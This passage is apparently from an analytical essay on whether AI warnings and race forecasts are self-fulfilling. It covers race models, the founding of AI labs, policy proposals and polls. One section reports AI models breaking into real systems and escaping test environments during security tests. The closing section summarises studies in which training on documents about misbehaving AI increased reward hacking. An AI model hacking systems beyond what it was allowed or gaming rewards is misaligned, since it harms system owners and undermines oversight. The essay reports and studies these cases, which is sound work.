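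Anthropic considers the contest real and undecided, and has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies keep a clear lead because they enforce chip controls and stop distillation. In the other, China catches up because they don't. These conditional forecasts are also an argument for a policy that would help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic may still be right, but readers should treat the scenarios as they would any other company's forecast about its own market.

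No one can observe whether China's leaders would have ignored superintelligence without the American story of a race, but the order of events partly supports the critics. China's 2017 plan and its chip fund came before most American talk of a race to AGI, so China already wanted to lead in AI. Its push to replace American chips became much more urgent after the export controls. The race story therefore probably intensified an existing contest. The part of the story most likely to be self-fulfilling is the belief that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything.

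The missile gap is a precedent in which a mistaken estimate helped to produce an arms race. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed Soviet lead and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was apparently four. The United States still deployed about 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force to match.

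AI evaluators have one advantage over the analysts of 1958, because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model. But they can't see unreleased models or count smuggled chips, so a large error about either could still last for years.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

Two formal models describe how safety changes when competitors learn how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) assumes that each team has a skill level c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". If e is 1, the team considers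 a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ. It prefers to overtake if:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the most caution it can take without letting the other team overtake it, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 75 per cent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader chooses full safety.

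Armstrong and his co-authors compared this case with one in which neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If enmity is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 without information, so the risk is 50 per cent. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk is 67 per cent. The leader is more careful with full information only if its lead exceeds 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

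The teams in this model always know the true size of the lead. But if a leader with a real lead of 0.6 believes a published estimate of 0.2, it will cut safety to 0.2 and needlessly raise the risk from 40 to 80 per cent. An exaggerated report that China has caught up could do the same kind of damage, as exaggerated reports of a missile gap did.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes an important assumption of the earlier model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In the 2023 model, a small lead in performance can raise the chance of winning by a lot or a little. The paper also covers the more realistic case in which each side knows its own ability but not its rival's.

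One paper found that revealing a rival's position has two opposite effects. Competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, and those who learn they are close cut corners to win. On balance, races were less dangerous when competitors knew each other's positions than when each knew only its own, except when the race was highly decisive. Knowing a rival's position therefore increases risk-taking if the two are close and both think a slight lead will decide the race.

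If AI spreads gradually through the two economies, the measured gap of three to eight months matters little, and publishing accurate estimates should calm people. If the first superintelligence gives its owner lasting control, a few months could decide who gets that control, and the same estimates become dangerous. The measurements don't show which case applies, so readers' beliefs about what a lead is worth affect how they react to the gap. Telling a government that the first country to build superintelligence will gain lasting control makes every later report of a close race more likely to reduce safety, whether or not the claim is true.

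When applied to companies, the models also suggest that the gap with China matters less than politicians assume. A leader's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival, whether that rival is foreign or domestic. When Kimi K3 came out, the two AI models ahead of it on the index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company had a closer competitor in the United States than in China. A smaller gap with China would hardly change the pressure they put on each other. It could still reduce safety by making the US government less willing to regulate them, or by raising the enmity in the model, since an American company may mind a Chinese victory more than a domestic one.

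## Warnings of AI catastrophe

People who thought AI might destroy humanity founded or funded several of the American companies that now compete most closely in AI. Critics conclude that the warnings sped up the technology they were meant to restrain. But other readers of the same warnings have called for pauses, inspections and bans.

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone also implies that it will be extremely powerful, which gives readers a reason to build it first as well as a reason for caution. In the discussion under *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines an entrepreneur who reasons that a machine strong enough to kill us all must also be strong enough to make us billionaires.

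The 1939 warning about the atomic bomb is a precedent. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and six years later the United States had the bomb, which Germany never came close to building.

A reader can fully accept the danger and still decide to build AGI. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres explains that many people who fear AGI believe somebody will build it eventually, and would rather it were careful people like themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company is working on AGI and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A worried reader starts a rival that is equally likely to finish first, expecting its chance to be 10 per cent and the overall risk to fall to 15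 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds 10 points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 25 per cent, even though the reader's company is still the safer one.

### Companies founded by worried people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about AI for about 20 years. In 2006 he helped start the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promises and dangers of AGI, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who then put $1.85 million into their new company, DeepMind, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile. A year later Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

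OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. On 25 May that year, he wrote to Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

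Altman also combined both reactions in public. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a conference in June 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". At the same event, he said that if he were president he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research.

Fear of DeepMind made the new OpenAI hurry. Before the launch in December 2015, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay, and the founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to do whatever it took to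 hire the best people.

In that email, Musk mainly objected to what he saw as DeepMind's wish for one mind to rule the world. A warning about who will control AI is a better reason to found a rival than a warning that nobody will be able to control it, because a second company can break a monopoly but can't make an uncontrollable machine safe. OpenAI's founders had both fears, and the emails don't show which mattered more.

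They also heard the objection early, in January 2016, when a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published version told Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Both men were willing to share less, but neither suggested building more slowly.

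Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that they "aren't confident it will go well". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first big funding round, of $124 million, and put in $25 million himself. Salon reports that Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced Tallinn of the danger, so in this case a warning led unusually directly to funding for an AI company. In early 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

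In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but the funding of DeepMind is well documented, and Altman knows first-hand why he started OpenAI.

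His remark is weaker evidence about warnings than it seems, because Yudkowsky wanted to build AGI as a young man, before he began warning about it. In 2001 he set up a mailing list open to discussion of "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Some of the people he influenced may have responded more to his early enthusiasm than to his later fears.

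### Whether commercial motives would have sufficed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the warnings backfired on a larger scale. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that people who announced that AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones that choose targets without a human, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned on the company and signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because he believed the hype. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

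Marcus names no investor who bought shares because of a warning, and he only guesses at Hegseth's motive. His argument also assumes that the warnings greatly exaggerated what the technology could do. In the summer of 2025 he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so companies had little need for outsiders' warnings to convince customers that their products were powerful.

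Some commenters on *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* reply that profit, power and status would have driven the field anyway. The OpenAI emails contain good evidence for this. Before OpenAI had released any product, other companies were already offering AI researchers very high pay, and a book about extinction wasn't the reason. In February 2016 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman listed what its recruits could earn elsewhere. One researcher was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, and Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered another about $1.25 million.

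Facebook and Google could make money from better image recognition and advertising without aiming at AGI. Around 2010 few investors would fund AGI research, so one introduction and $1.85 million could determine whether a company got started. By 2024 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, about 7,000 times as much. By that point, a warning that brought in another $2 million would have made no difference. The commercial reply is therefore convincing for the years since ChatGPT but much less so for earlier years. Without the warnings, several large companies would probably still be building powerful AI today, but they might have started some years later.

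Another commenter asks what worried people were supposed to do instead, arguing that if nobody had written about the danger, companies would still have built AI, perhaps a little more slowly, and nobody would have prepared for it. This is a fair defence of warning in general, but a weaker one of founding or funding a company, which was a separate decision.

### The letters of 2023 and what governments did

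In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of the two texts included the leading scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Musk and Altman.

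No leading company paused, but governments took notice. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament that September, according to a review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). A year later the Commission put Bengio in charge of one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

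The speech is weak evidence that the warning changed a law, because the Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before either letter. Negotiators later added the rules on general-purpose models in response to ChatGPT as well as the warnings. The link is clearer in California, where the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

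President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the order placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce has lasted longer and is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models for extreme risks.

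Bareis and colleagues also claim that Musk's alliance with Trump and Vice President Vance's ties to technology investors helped make existential risk central to American policy. That is hard to reconcile with the administration's decision to revoke the one federal order that dealt with such risks. "Doomer" is also a term of abuse in Washington, according to DT Next's profile of Yudkowsky.

### The proposals of 2026

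In 2026, warnings came increasingly from inside AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An employee who signs such a letter and keeps working at the company is responding to both messages.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. All four had founded AI companies, either after expressing fears about AI or before doing so publicly. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers of the most advanced models to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a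 much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

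| Proposal or rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause on training (2023 letter) | Never adopted |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | Operating as the AI Security Institute |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Request to the US government |
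| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Introduced in Congress, not passed |
| Amodei's legislative plan (November 2026) | Proposal |

The European rules are the strongest entry with legal force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. In 2025, a year after the veto, California adopted the weaker SB 53, which is also in force and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these rules slows AI development by a fixed period, so more than three years of prominent warnings have not produced the pause that the first letter's signatories called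 for. They have led to inspection powers and reporting requirements, which may well reduce the risk.

### Incidents that also changed opinion

Most Americans are now wary of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of adults said development was too fast and only 8 per cent said it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac survey, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

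The warnings explain only part of this, because people had also seen AI cause trouble. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but somebody had connected the models to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. In the same weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and attention to the subject rose sharply.

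A poll in October can't separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of the resignation. The dates tell us a little more about what prompted the proposals. The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, so public alarm about the incidents can't have prompted it, though some signatories may already have known about them. Amodei's call and the Sanders–Casar bill came after the disclosure.

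Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their systems had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents seem to have mattered more in Europe than any forecast, but earlier warnings can affect how officials understand such incidents and whether they have the legal power to act on them. That power is uncertain here, since some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

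### Warnings and favourable regulation

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, regards the companies' warnings as a bid for power. He argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves indispensable as the guardians of a dangerous technology and draw attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

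Costly rules can protect large companies. If testing and inspection cost $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one. The OpenAI emails show that Altman was already thinking about the timing of public appeals in June 2015. He and Musk had been planning a letter on regulation, and Altman suggested delaying it until their laboratory was under way. He could then publish it as someone who was building AI and had been considering what limits the world needed. The delay was clearly a calculation about influence, though the limits might have been good.

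Amodei's plan would not obviously favor Anthropic, because it covers only the most advanced developers and small companies could avoid its burdens. The wait of up to 90 days is also about as long as the lead that the best American models had over China's best open model in early December. A company that waited alone could lose its position, which explains why Amodei wants a law that also binds his American competitors. If all the leaders had to wait, they would stay in the same order. That would suit Anthropic, but a sincere person in Amodei's position would ask for the same rule.

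Warnings can also cost companies money, even if executives invented the danger as marketing. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five developers to block further work on the most advanced models. The suit cites the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Chatbot subscribers had already sued four companies in September, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

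Suspicion of the companies' motives also weakens their warnings, because officials who dismiss them all as lobbying are less likely to take precautions. Investors have less reason to discount the claim that AI is powerful, since they can check it against sales.

### How far warnings change the risk

The next warning can have the opposite effect from past warnings as a whole. Before about 2020, the main readers were technology investors, donors and young researchers, who could start a company within months. DT Next's profile mentions employees at leading AI companies who say Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Few officials were listening. The warnings of that period probably increased competition more than caution, although they also created the research field of AI safety, whose methods the companies now use.

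Nearly everyone who might found an AI company because of a warning has already had the chance. Another alarming forecast adds little to the race, because the companies already have money and rivals. Governments have done much less of what they could do, so a more widely believed warning could still change their behaviour considerably. The overall effect of a warning depends on whether companies or governments respond more, as in the invented example of inspectors and hasty companies, and the balance has probably shifted towards governments.

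The net slope for the chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore probably slightly negative now, perhaps around −0.1, though it could be slightly positive. Gross dependence may be 0.3 or more. These estimates are less certain than those for chips or share prices because nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe, before or after a warning.

### Why a successful warning looks false

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade without new safety rules and 5 per cent with them. Governments adopt the rules, no catastrophe occurs, and critics call the 30 per cent forecast a false alarm. A decade without catastrophe would be weak evidence about the warning whether or not the rules were adopted, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance with them and 70 per cent without.

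The Y2K bug shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning prevented a disaster or was wrong. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few systems failed in January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, while the programmers said they had removed it. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and South Korea, provide a better test. They also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the effort was unnecessary. This kind of comparison would be impossible after a global AI catastrophe, because no country would be unaffected.

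The researcher Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, did not expect the ruling classes to make the reforms that would avert a revolution. Schubert suggests that the bias arises partly because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how millions of people will react to it, and partly because people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

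Forecasters who leave out how people respond will tend to overstate the risk of AI catastrophe. The literature appears open to this criticism. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or people's capacity to act.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on sleepwalk bias. A handful of famous averted disasters proves little, because people forget the fisheries that collapsed despite years of warnings. Schubert presents the bias as one consideration among several and doesn't claim that people always act in time. His argument also assumes that people's reactions make disaster less likely, but the founders of OpenAI responded to the danger by starting a competing AI lab. A forecaster who corrects for sleepwalk bias should therefore allow for reactions that increase the risk as well as those that reduce it.

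### Conditional forecasts and their limits

A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by publishing both numbers, 30 per cent without the rules and 5 per cent with them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's idea, recommends such conditional forecasts for AI. A commenter on the essay points out that a single figure can also be accurate if it is a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after people react to it. But officials couldn't learn from that figure alone that the rules reduce the risk by 25 percentage points.

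Conditional forecasts could also explain some of the disagreement about AI risk, part of which may come from unstated assumptions about how society will respond. Yudkowsky once told a writer profiling him that there was a 99.5 per cent chance of AI killing him, while the writer put the chance of a catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent. If two forecasters both put the risk at 30 per cent without new rules and 5 per cent with them, but one thinks the rules are 80 per cent likely and the other 20 per cent, the first will publish a risk of 10 per cent and the second 25, although they disagree only about how likely the rules are. Such assumptions can't explain the whole gap between Yudkowsky and the writer, since Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

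Stating the condition also makes a warning less frightening. According to the essay, climate scientists who predict the warming they expect, including the effect of future policies, may weaken the fear that leads governments to adopt those policies. Schubert notes that a flat prediction of disaster can move people more than a statement about what would happen if nobody acted, since everyone knows that somebody will act. Forecasters who want to prevent a catastrophe therefore have a motive to leave the condition out. Even if they include it, newspapers may drop it, just as many readers ignored the label on Citrini's scenario.

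The condition in a conditional forecast also has to be precise. "If governments regulate AI" could mean the European fines or the Sanders–Casar ban, and a forecaster who doesn't specify which can always claim afterwards that the condition wasn't met.

The most famous conditional forecast about AI is the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means a superintelligence made with anything like current methods. They want a treaty to prevent anyone from ever building one. Nobody could show that the forecast was right if the treaty succeeded, and nobody would survive to confirm it if someone built a superintelligence and the forecast was right.

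Stating a warning as a conditional forecast does not remove its message that AI will be powerful. An investor who reads that superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe without rules and 5 per cent with them still learns that the forecaster expects superintelligence. Conditional forecasts therefore do little to discourage a reader who wants to build it first, though they make it easier to judge a forecaster fairly and to choose a policy.

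### AI models as readers

Warnings of AI catastrophe may also affect the AI models trained on them, as some critics of *AI 2027* suggested. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that models cheated more on tasks after training on invented documents that described Claude as prone to cheating, even though the documents didn't show how to cheat. Standard further training removed the worst behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these differences but did not erase them. The results suggest that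 a forecast of misbehaving AI can be slightly self-fulfilling even if no person believes it, and that developers can counter the effect by adding examples of well-behaved AI, without anyone having to stop publishing warnings. They don't show that published warnings have made any leading model dangerous, because both experiments used large amounts of artificial text and the second used small models.
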